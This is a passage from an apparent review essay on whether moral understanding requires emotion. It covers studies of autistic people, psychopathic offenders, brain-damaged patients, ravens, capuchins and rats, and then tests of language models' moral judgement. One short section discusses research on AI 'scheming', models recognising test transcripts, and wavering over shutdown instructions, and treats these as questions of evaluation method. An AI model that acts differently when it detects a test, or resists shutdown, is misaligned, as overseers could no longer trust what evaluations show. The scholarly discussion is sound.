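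Autistic people also differ a good deal from one another. About half have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own emotions, compared with roughly one in twenty other people. In 2016, Indrajeet Patil and colleagues asked autistic adults about dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. On average they answered much like everyone else, so a tester who looked only at the average would have missed two opposite tendencies. Participants with more alexithymia were more willing to do the harm, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim. Those with more autistic traits were less willing, apparently because such situations distressed them more.

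Autistic writers have objected to the whole debate. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), a blog post by an autistic author, criticises the common argument that morality requires understanding other people and that autistic people can't fully do this. It describes Deborah Barnbaum's version as the most extreme, because it excludes autistic people from the moral community. In Nathan Stout's milder version, they struggle with the "fine-grained features of moral judgment". The autistic sociologist Damian Milton has argued since 2012 that non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic people. Most tests of empathy use non-autistic faces and manners, so they record only autistic people's mistakes. Some of what Kennett called clumsiness may be this mutual misunderstanding.

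Some people work out what someone feels by explicit reasoning or by asking, rather than by glancing at a face, and they can reach the same moral conclusions as people who read faces. So there is a second route to one part of moral understanding. This is poor evidence that anyone can understand morality without feeling, since the people who take this route mostly do feel for others.

### Blair's prisoners and the forced choice

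Psychopathy looks like better evidence, because a lack of empathy and guilt is part of the diagnosis. Clinicians usually score it from interviews and records, using a checklist that also covers superficial charm, dishonesty and poor impulse control.

In 1995, Blair gave ten psychopathic and ten other offenders a version of Turiel's test, which asks whether an act such as hitting would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, all twenty had been charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic ones answered the same way for moral and conventional rules. Blair thought children learn the difference by reacting to a victim's distress, and that a child who doesn't react never learns it. The philosopher Neil Levy concluded that,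 for psychopaths, stealing is no more wrong than double-parking.

The details of the result don't fit that conclusion well. If the psychopathic offenders had thought hitting was wrong only because of a rule, they should have said it would be fine without the rule. Instead they said nearly everything would still be wrong, including talking in class. Blair suggested they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, mentions another reading, that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

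The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes an experiment by Edward Royzman and colleagues that suggests a more ordinary explanation. People who did badly on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. So some people who fail Turiel's test may just be bad at imagining that a rule has changed. This could be true of Blair's offenders even though they had normal intelligence, because intelligent people can be unreflective.

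Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to test prisoners' moral judgment without giving them an incentive to look reformed. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), they gave 109 prisoners a list of bad acts, told them that half the acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to pick those out. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did.

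The new format could have changed the result. A prisoner might think that all ten acts on a list would be wrong without a rule, but be 95% sure about the five violent acts and 85% sure about the five breaches of etiquette. In Blair's version he would answer "still wrong" ten times and appear unable to tell the two kinds apart. In the forced-choice version he would have to pick five, so he would pick the five he is surest about and get a perfect score. How sure he has to be before calling an act wrong affects his result in Blair's version but not in the forced-choice version, which depends only on how he ranks the acts.

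But a prisoner could get the order right without grasping any reasons, for example by ranking the acts by how long a sentence each would carry. Levy similarly objects that the new instructions in effect asked prisoners what most people think, a kind of question an anthropologist can answer about a tribe whose morality she rejects. Telling prisoners how many acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in responses, and that prisoners with high scores on the emotional part of the checklist did somewhat worse. He suspects that psychopaths have learned how other people use the word "wrong" but don't believe the judgements they make.

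If Levy's suspicion is right, psychopaths who are asked the right questions and have nothing to gain by lying should deny that some of these rules bind them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an American online study that comes fairly close to testing this. Some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits were only mistaken about society's standards, the traits should have affected answers to both questions equally. The results suggested that such people differ partly in what they think society accepts and partly in their own standards. So Levy is probably partly right, at least about members of the public who score high on psychopathic traits.

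A language model that has read millions of people's opinions could do very well at the anthropologist's task, whether or not it understood why the acts were wrong.

The test itself is also open to dispute, since philosophers have never agreed on what makes a judgement a moral one. Levy points out that pinching someone hurts but is less serious than blocking a motorway ramp at rush hour, and that boxers can waive their right not to be punched. Victor Kumar thinks Blair's study shows that psychopaths have only a partial grasp of moral concepts, and that seems about right.

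### How much psychopathy changes moral judgement

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some of the studies used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that would kill five people. Others measured how people reason about problems such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in moral judgement.

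Even 0.14 may be too high. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for five as a sign of abnormal judgement, though many philosophers think it is correct. Severe psychopathy might have larger effects, though, since only seven of the samples came from forensic settings and most participants were students or members of the public who had filled in a questionnaire. The analysis also didn't include studies that used Turiel's test, so it can't settle the dispute between Blair and Aharoni.

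Larger differences appeared when researchers asked people which considerations matter to them. In a separate analysis of such questionnaires, people with higher psychopathy scores gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17). The correlation for loyalty (−0.07) was not significant. These questionnaires probably measure what people care about more than what they understand. Someone could rate suffering as unimportant and still know which acts cause it and why other people object to them.

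*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes an experiment that tried to separate moral judgment from choice. Tassy and colleagues gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked both "Is it acceptable to do this?" and "Would you do it?" Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would harm one person to save others, but no more likely to say that it was acceptable. In an earlier small study, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other people did, and similarly concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

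None of these studies proves that psychopaths understand values in Hills's sense, because choosing between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" doesn't require giving a reason or applying it to a new case. The studies do show that people can sort cases correctly while being fairly indifferent to what they are sorting. Semler draws on this possibility in suggesting that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents.

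It is unclear whether psychopaths are as indifferent to others as their reputation suggests. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, a meta-analysis of 477 records, found that people with high psychopathy scores were 0.40 standard deviations lower than others in affective empathy and 0.22 lower in cognitive empathy. If affective empathy scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a random person from the high-psychopathy group would have more affective empathy than a random person from the other group about 39% of the time. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* combined eight studies, mostly of male offenders, and found practically no relationship between the two (a correlation of −0.01).

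Individual cases can be more extreme. Robert Hare, the psychologist who developed the standard checklist, reported the case of an imprisoned rapist who was asked why he had no empathy for his victims. The man said he knew they were frightened but didn't really understand it, and that he had been frightened himself and hadn't found it unpleasant. If he was telling the truth, he was in something like Nora's position with fear. He could recognise it and predict what frightened people do, but he couldn't see from his own experience why it was bad.

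### Brain damage in adulthood and in infancy

Psychopathy usually appears early in life, so studying psychopaths can't show whether emotion matters for acquiring moral understanding or for using it later. Studying people with brain damage can help, because the damage happens at different ages. Researchers long suspected that psychopaths also have something wrong with the medial frontal cortex, which includes the ventromedial region. But Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* and found mostly no relationship, so patients with brain damage should be considered separately from psychopaths.

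In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to six adults with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. The patients had normal intelligence but showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. They agreed with other people on most of the scenarios, including easy cases in which someone kills for selfish reasons, but differed on the hardest ones. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the question is whether to smother the baby. The patients were much more likely than others to approve.

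So emotion seems to affect how adults weigh a terrible act against its benefits, but they don't need the usual emotional responses to see that ordinary murder is wrong. The patients may not have been wrong about the hard cases. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, might say the damage had removed a bias.

An earlier patient, EVR, had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. Afterwards he made disastrous decisions about money, work and marriage. But when Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested his moral reasoning in 1991, he did as well as healthy people or better. He could explain what a person in a dilemma should do and why. Giving such explanations is closer to Hills's idea of understanding than anything Aharoni's prisoners had to do.

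Early brain damage is a bigger problem for the view that moral understanding can do without emotion. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage as babies. One was run over by a vehicle at fifteen months, and the other had a tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole and showed no remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned badly about moral dilemmas, thinking mainly about avoiding punishment, as young children do.

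Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2014. People whose damage occurred in childhood or adolescence were more likely than others to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. People whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts as firmly as anyone else.

These studies suggest that people need ordinary emotional responses more for acquiring moral understanding than for using it. The evidence is thin, because very few people have such damage. It is also hard to be sure that a lack of emotion was the cause. The damaged region also helps people learn from reward and punishment of every kind. And a child who keeps getting into trouble may lose friends and miss much of the experience that teaches other children about fairness.

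Still, the two young adults are a problem for the view that language alone can teach values. They had heard and could understand their parents' explanations of right and wrong, so on that view they should have reasoned better than they did. One possible reply is that they didn't pay attention because they didn't care about what was being explained. A language model can't ignore such explanations, because training penalises it for every bad prediction, including predictions about what people say when they explain why something is wrong. That might make up for the lack of the emotions that lead a child to pay attention.

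### Accidents and failed attempts

Young and other researchers have given all three groups similar stories about intention and harm. In a typical story, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee. There are four versions, because the powder can be sugar or poison and she can believe it is either one. In one version, she kills her friend by accident because she thinks the poison is sugar. In another, she tries to kill her friend but fails because the powder she thinks is poison is actually sugar. Most people judge the failed attempt much more harshly than the accident.

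The three groups departed from this pattern. In a 2011 study by Joseph Moran, Young and colleagues, autistic adults did not reliably judge accidents less harshly than failed attempts. They had passed a test of understanding false beliefs, so they probably knew that the woman meant no harm but gave her intention less weight. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidents more permissible than other offenders did, perhaps because the victim's suffering didn't trouble them. Young and others found in 2010 that patients with ventromedial damage were unusually lenient about failed attempts, including attempted murder, possibly because they react less to an intention, which they have to imagine, than to an actual injury.

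These were all small studies, and the explanations are partly guesswork. But the groups gave mostly normal answers when the woman's intention matched the result, as when she meant to poison her friend and did. Their answers were unusual only when the two didn't match, as in the accidental poisoning. A language model might also answer every easy case normally, in which case only cases like the accidental poisoning would show how it weighs intention against harm.

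Treating psychopaths as the nearest human equivalent of an AI without feelings, as people sometimes do, exaggerates what psychopaths lack. They get angry and bored, and most of them know what it is to be hurt. Even the patients with ventromedial damage have strong feelings about some things. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had such patients play a game in which one person proposes how to split ten dollars and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The patients rejected insultingly small shares more often than other people did. Like the judge who became paralysed after years of acting among other people, each of them had learned about fairness before the damage.

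## Animal studies and the testing of unfamiliar minds

Even people with unusual emotions have human brains and grew up among other people. Animals offer a wider range of comparisons, because some behave similarly to humans despite having very different brains. Animals also can't tell researchers what they are thinking, so psychologists have spent more than a century learning to test minds they can't question.

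### Ravens and apes that save tools

In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from a set of suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to wait in another room. The apes often took a suitable tool with them and brought it back an hour later, and some did so after a night's wait. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar results for five ravens that had learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it. With the box out of sight, the ravens usually picked the stone from a tray of objects and used it when the box came back, which in one version of the test was 17 hours later.

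Ravens and apes both seem able to choose something that is useless now because they will need it later. Their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago and probably couldn't do this, so the ability seems to have evolved twice, which biologists call convergence. An ape's planning depends on its neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. A raven's brain has dense clusters of neurons instead, and weighs about 15 grams, less than a twentieth of a bonobo's. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, give differences of this kind as one reason not to infer from an animal's brain areas whether it has empathy.

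Bechtel and Mundale, who doubt that real cases of multiple realisation are common, could reply that bird and mammal brains may be more alike than they look. In 2020, anatomists found that nerve fibres in the bird forebrain cross in a pattern rather like that of the mammalian cortex. Both brains are also made of neurons, so the ravens show at most that planning doesn't require a neocortex.

It is also uncertain whether the ravens were planning. They had already earned food with the stone, so they may just have come to like it. In 2018, Johan Lind simulated a simple learner that gives higher values to whatever has led to reward, and it reproduced much of the ravens' and apes' success. The same doubt applies to nearly every impressive animal behaviour, including behaviour that looks moral.

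### Capuchins and unequal pay

The most famous example concerns fairness. For *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had pairs of capuchin monkeys sit side by side and take turns handing back a small rock in exchange for food. When both received cucumber, the five females in the study completed 95% of their exchanges, according to CBS News' *Even Monkeys Believe In Fair Play*. The figure fell to 60% when the partner received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, and to 20% when the partner got the grape without doing anything. Some of the monkeys threw the rock or the cucumber out of the chamber.

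A simpler explanation is disappointment, since a monkey that can see grapes may refuse cucumber no matter who gets the grapes. Brosnan and de Waal tested this by putting grapes where the partner usually sat, with no partner there, and refusals still went up. They argued that these refusals became rarer during a session, as if the monkey were getting used to the grapes, but became more common when a partner was getting grapes for nothing. This is weak evidence with only five monkeys, because all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen.

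Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, collected the original data from 23 studies of inequity aversion, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. The odds that an animal would refuse its food were about 67% higher when a better food was visible. Among trials with a better food visible, their best estimate was that the odds of refusal were the same whether or not a partner received it, with a margin of error from about 32% lower to 41% higher.

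That result is strong evidence against a general sense of fairness in animals, but weaker evidence against one in capuchins. Only three studies, with 30 capuchins, allowed the second comparison. In those studies, the odds of refusal were 39% higher when a partner got the better food, with a margin of error from 14% lower to more than double. The analysis also left out experiments with dogs, which often report aversion to unequal treatment but measure it differently.

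Bonobos may be an exception. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) found that bonobos refused food more often when a partner got better food. They then had either a person or a machine hand out the food, because earlier work suggested that chimpanzees refused out of disappointment in the person. The bonobos refused most when a machine favoured their partner, which disappointment in a person can't explain. But they didn't refuse more often when a person favoured their partner, although they had in the first experiment. Only six bonobos took part, and Radovanović and colleagues have no good explanation for the conflicting results.

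Even a clear dislike of getting less would be only a small part of understanding fairness. Brosnan told CBS News that the monkeys with the grapes didn't react to the unfairness. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out another difference from people, who often reject an unfair split when doing so leaves the other person with nothing too. A capuchin that throws away its cucumber makes the outcome more unequal. Someone who understood why the ill apple-picker deserves a share could also see that the picker deserved it when the extra apples were their own, or when they were only watching.

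### Rats that free a cagemate

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a rat in an arena with its cagemate shut in a tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping over a door, which took rats about a week to learn. After twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were regularly freeing their cagemates. Only 5 of 40 control rats regularly opened the tube when it was empty or held a toy. When a second tube held five chocolate chips, rats opened both tubes about equally fast, and the freed cagemate ate 1.5 chips on average.

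The free rat may have opened the door because it wanted company. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the tube so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate area. Nine rats that already knew how to open the door kept doing so, but stopped when the tube was empty. Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014), in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, found that rats with no earlier experience did not keep opening the door for a cagemate they couldn't join. Later results also conflict. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats that had been freeing a companion kept opening the box when it was empty. But Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, found that rats opened the tube more often and faster when it held a cagemate than when it was empty.

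Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, question whether the trapped rat needs rescuing. They describe an earlier experiment in which rats spent ten minutes locked in a tube and then learned to press a lever to get back in. In their own experiment, rats they had repeatedly locked in a tube still spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. Rats are burrowing animals, so a tube may feel safe to them. But the tube was open during that session, and rats that like being in a tube could still hate being locked in it.

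Water makes a better test because it is easier to believe that a soaked rat is unhappy. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* describes an experiment in which rats opened a door for a companion in a pool of water but not when the pool was dry. It also reports that rats on an anti-anxiety drug still opened a tube for chocolate but didn't free a cagemate. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants, mentions rats that pulled a chain to let a soaked rat into a chamber the helpers couldn't reach.

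So the other rat's distress probably matters to the rescuer, although company and habit matter too. It is harder to tell whether the rescuer wants to help. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues accept that it may be trying to end its own distress, and a person might switch off a neighbour's car alarm for the same reason. Newen and colleagues think more rat experiments won't show that rats either have or lack empathy. They prefer to rate each species on five dimensions, including noticing what another animal feels, noticing what situation it is in, and responding flexibly.

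### Rowlands on being moved by reasons

Suppose rats do free each other because the other rat is suffering. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that this could be enough for them to act morally. He distinguishes a moral subject, which sometimes acts for moral reasons such as another's distress, from a moral agent, which can also scrutinise those reasons and is responsible for what it does. Rowlands thinks some animals may be moral subjects even if none are moral agents.

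Followers of Kant object that an impulse you can't examine just happens to you, and so can't be a moral motive. Rowlands replies that examining an impulse doesn't obviously put you in control of it. Your thoughts about the impulse might just happen to you too, and thinking about those thoughts raises the same problem again. He asks instead whether the animal's emotion reliably tracks what is good or bad about the situation. A rat that responds to a companion's suffering would meet this condition, but a rat that responds only to the volume of the companion's squeaks would not.

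Being moved by a reason in this way falls short of understanding a value in Hills's sense. If a keeper had isolated a rat because it had an infectious disease, its cagemate would presumably let it out anyway. A moral agent could ask whether the isolated rat's distress was a good enough reason to release it in this case. Language models are almost the opposite of the cagemate, since they readily discuss whether a reason is good, but it is unclear whether such reasons influence what they do.

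### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was not cheating, and Hans could often answer strangers too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when the questioner didn't. Hans was watching for a tiny head movement that people made, without realising it, when he reached the right number. Pfungst then played the horse himself and could tell what number people had in mind by watching them count his taps.

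Hans was unusually good at reading people. Pfungst discovered this by changing something that wouldn't matter to a horse that could do arithmetic. Removing the tears from the story of the boy with the stammer is the same kind of test, because his humiliation is just as bad if the story doesn't mention them.

A few years before Hans became famous, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him poke his head through the railings in various places until he happened to lift the latch, and then slowly get better at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought Tony understood latches.

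The philosopher Elliott Sober and others have criticised Morgan's canon. It makes researchers less likely to overestimate an animal's abilities, but more likely to underestimate them. It is also often unclear which explanation is simpler. Someone who denies that ravens plan may have to explain their choices of the stone, the token and each new object by separate learned preferences, while planning would explain all of these choices. Morgan later added that researchers may appeal to a higher ability if they have independent evidence that the animal has it. The canon is most useful as advice to look for an experiment in which the two explanations predict different results. Assuming that any unfamiliar mechanism must be a lower one is the error that Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

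Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, apply a similar principle to AI. Researchers had shown that language models can often tell whether a transcript comes from a test, and concluded that the models know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues compare the models to a network that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes. Nobody would conclude from this ability that the network knows whether its own computer is indoors.

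### Povinelli's problem

Sometimes it is hard to see how any experiment could separate the two explanations. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in competition for food. The subordinate tended to go for the food that its rival couldn't see, as if it knew what its rival could see. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued that such results can't show this:

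1. A chimpanzee can't observe what another chimpanzee sees. It has to infer this from a cue, such as a clear line between the other's eyes and the food.
2. If it knows that cue, it can also learn what others do when the cue is present. For example, they take the food.
3. So it can predict what its rival will do from the cue alone, without any idea of seeing.

One solution, proposed by Povinelli and by Cecilia Heyes, is to give an animal first-hand experience of something it has never seen affect anyone else. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues did this in 2019 with barriers that looked identical from a distance. Up close, some apes found that they could see through their barrier, and others found that they couldn't. All then watched a film in which someone moved an object while a man stood behind such a barrier. Only the apes whose barrier had been opaque tended to look towards where the object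 had been, as if they expected the man to search there.

In 2016, Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues did something similar with ravens, which hide food and guard it from rivals. The ravens first learned to look into the next room through a peephole. Later, a loudspeaker next door played the sounds of another raven while they were hiding food. When the peephole was open, they hid the food more hurriedly, as they do when a rival is watching. They couldn't have been reading a rival's behaviour, because they had no rival to look at.

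A sceptic can still say that the animals learned a rule about their own behaviour, such as "from behind this barrier, you can't react to what happens in front of it", and then applied it to others. But each new experiment makes the sceptic's list of rules longer. The psychologist Andrew Whiten pointed out that connecting five cues directly to four responses takes twenty rules, but nine are enough if all the cues lead to one internal state and that state leads to all the responses. At some point it is simpler to say that the animal represents what others can see.

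The same reasoning applies to values. A nod, an oath and a signature can each create a promise, and a promise affects who is to blame, whether an apology is due and what happens if the recipient cancels it. A system that handles new combinations of these signals and consequences probably represents promises in some general way, rather than having learned each combination separately.

### Bad tests and revealing mistakes

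A failed test can be as misleading as a successful one. Early researchers thought that dogs lacked object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden things. In the usual test, the experimenter put a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there, and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, but *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) explains that the container was distracting them. Later studies using several other measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

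Researchers can learn more from a failure if it has a distinctive pattern. In 2002, Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Marc Hauser let babies about a year old watch someone put crackers one at a time into two buckets. The babies crawled to the bucket with more when the choice was one or two crackers, or two or three. But they chose at random between two and four, which a rough sense of quantity would make easier than two and three. The result fits if the babies were tracking each cracker separately and could manage only about three in a bucket. Their success with two and three fitted several explanations, but their failure with two and four ruled most of them out. Alex Taylor and colleagues call looking for such patterns signature testing, and have proposed it for both animals and AI.

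van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give an example of such an error in AI. Researchers trained a model on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly. When they added valid but unusual detours, its performance collapsed. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers, so the model had learned common journeys without learning a coherent layout of the city. The authors think that the range of the training data matters. A model trained on random games of Othello, a board game, passed a similar test, but one trained on games from human championships failed it, probably because good players rarely reach most of the possible positions.

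People's writing about morality may cover some kinds of cases much more than others. A tester could therefore add an unusual development to a familiar case. For example, suppose a dying friend asked you to burn her letters, but later asked her son to collect them from you. A model that still recommended burning them would probably be following the usual story about deathbed promises. However, if developers correct such an error after someone publishes it, they may remove the evidence without changing how the model reaches its other answers.

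### Nim and the language models

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers don't want ("scheming") with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to confirm such results with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the teachers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs long, but it only repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in various orders, and he may just have kept signing until someone gave him the orange.

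Washoe's "water bird" is hard to interpret because both water and a bird were present, so she may have been signing about each separately. Nobody can tell whether she had invented a name without knowing how often she combined two signs in ways that made no sense. A chatbot's wise remark about a deathbed promise is hard to interpret for the same reason if nobody counts how often it says something foolish. Summerfield and colleagues recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurs, including control conditions, stating in advance what would count as evidence, and avoiding words like "pretend" unless the experiment supports them. They also suggest comparing an alarming scenario with a mundane one. If a model wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting itself down, researchers should check whether it wavers just as much between two conflicting instructions about which dessert to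 recommend.

These recommendations mostly guard against giving a system too much credit. Terrace's critics thought he had given Nim too little, because Nim had dozens of teachers and spent much of his time being drilled in a bare room. Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to guard against both errors. They mention networks that recognised objects in photographs as well as people do, but failed after changes too small for anyone to see. They also describe language models that did badly on sums such as 100100100 + 999999, partly because their software splits long numbers into awkward pieces. The models did much better when researchers reduced that problem.

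Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison is limited in one respect because AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly. A careful study that finds no sign of an ability in an AI system may be out of date within months. Another difference is that a language model has probably been trained on text about Clever Hans, Nim and most of the moral dilemmas that psychologists have published, whereas Nim had not read about the tests he took.

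## Tests of language models on moral cases

The simplest way to test a language model's moral judgement is to ask people to rate its answers. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 299 American adults pairs of short passages explaining why an act was right or wrong. A person had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Before participants knew this, they rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including intelligence and trustworthiness. Once they knew, they could usually tell which passages were GPT-4's, possibly because those seemed too good. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. Raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful.

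Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* classes such comparisons as moral Turing tests, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation. These tests can't separate understanding from imitation, because the raters see only the finished text. Someone who copied out one of Appiah's old columns would score as well as Appiah. Ratings also depend on length, fluency and tone. Post-training pushes models towards replies that raters like, so a high score partly shows that this training worked.

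Comparing a model's verdicts with those of most people has a similar weakness. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematics questions. It would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They also cite Albrecht and others (2022), who studied models that outscored people on a set of ethics questions. Albrecht's team could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally relevant.

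### Models that have read the test

Researchers call a test contaminated when the model's training text included the test cases, often along with people's answers and arguments about them. One case that Kilov and colleagues used is the story of Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can raise only half of what a druggist charges for the drug that would save her. Psychologists have discussed Heinz for more than half a century, so a model that answers well may be relying more on their commentary than on its own reasoning.

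Newly written cases prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but it may still imitate people who understand a value, because training text also describes how they behave. They admit doubt, consider the other side, and ask questions like "Did she ever release you from the promise?" If a friend asked that about the letters, you would take it as a sign that she understood promises. A model could ask it about a new case having learned only that thoughtful advisers ask such questions. Testers should therefore give a model little credit for sounding thoughtful, and more for picking out the question that matters in a particular case.

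*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, the *Nature* paper that distinguished moral performance from moral competence, uses the term "facsimile problem" for the general worry that a model may reproduce the appearance of moral reasoning without the understanding that normally lies behind it. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, designed to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, designed to find evidence that a model responds to the right considerations.

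The adversarial questions must be new to every model, and a familiar-looking answer should be wrong. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, mentions an example involving artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. In such a case, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. The son would then be both the child's father and the child's genetic half-brother. There may be reasons to hesitate, but incest isn't one of them, since no relatives have had sex. A model that had only learned which words go with the taboo might still object that this is incest.

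Haas and colleagues also point out that moral judgements depend on many details at once. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They want testers to prepare a range of relevant and irrelevant details and swap them in and out of each question.

They also point out that moral norms vary between cultures, so one answer key won't work for everyone. They suggest that an international effort may have to write tests for particular cultures. This would help with customs, but a model could still pass every local test by learning what each culture expects, just as an anthropologist can report a tribe's morality without accepting it.

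### What 69 studies measured

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and mid-2025, that evaluated language models' moral abilities. In all but one, the models had to give verdicts. Three-quarters of the papers compared those verdicts with a reference answer, usually from experts or people recruited online. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent in judging similar cases, or the same case on different occasions. Only three examined whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

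The test sets ranged from eight medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. In 66 of the papers the sets were fixed, so later models may have seen them in training. Almost all the cases came with the important facts already selected and everything else removed. Snoswell and colleagues think this preparation completes 99% of the task before the model sees the case. They found only one possible exception, a study in which models played text adventure games and had to pick out the important facts from a stream of events.

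One proposal is to test whether a model is reasonable rather than whether it matches a reference answer. By this standard, a reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Blind people's mistaken belief that hippos are furry was informative for a reason similar to the last requirement, since it followed from something true about mammals. But someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable.

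### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Kilov and colleagues, a team that includes all three authors of the survey, tried to test the part of moral judgement that ready-made cases leave out. They gave models five tasks for each case:

1. List the features of the situation that matter morally.
2. Divide 100 points among those features according to their importance.
3. Say why each feature matters.
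4. Combine these reasons into an overall judgement.
5. Say what further information would help.

The third and fourth tasks resemble some of Hills's six abilities. The first task is closer to what McDowell's kind person does when she notices that her friend is in trouble.

The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 from Meta, and DeepSeek V3. In the first experiment, the models and 22 members of the public answered twelve standard cases, including Heinz's. The researchers kept the best human answer for each case. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task. GPT-4o did best, beating the human answers on every task except reaching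 a clear overall judgement.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new cases based on unpublished stories, removing morally loaded words and adding irrelevant details. They also collected new answers from the public and added answers from professional philosophers. This time, three of the six models did worse than the public at finding the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them.

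Kilov and colleagues report their estimates as log-odds, which convert to the share of comparisons a model should win against the human answer. The shares below are for the task of finding relevant features.

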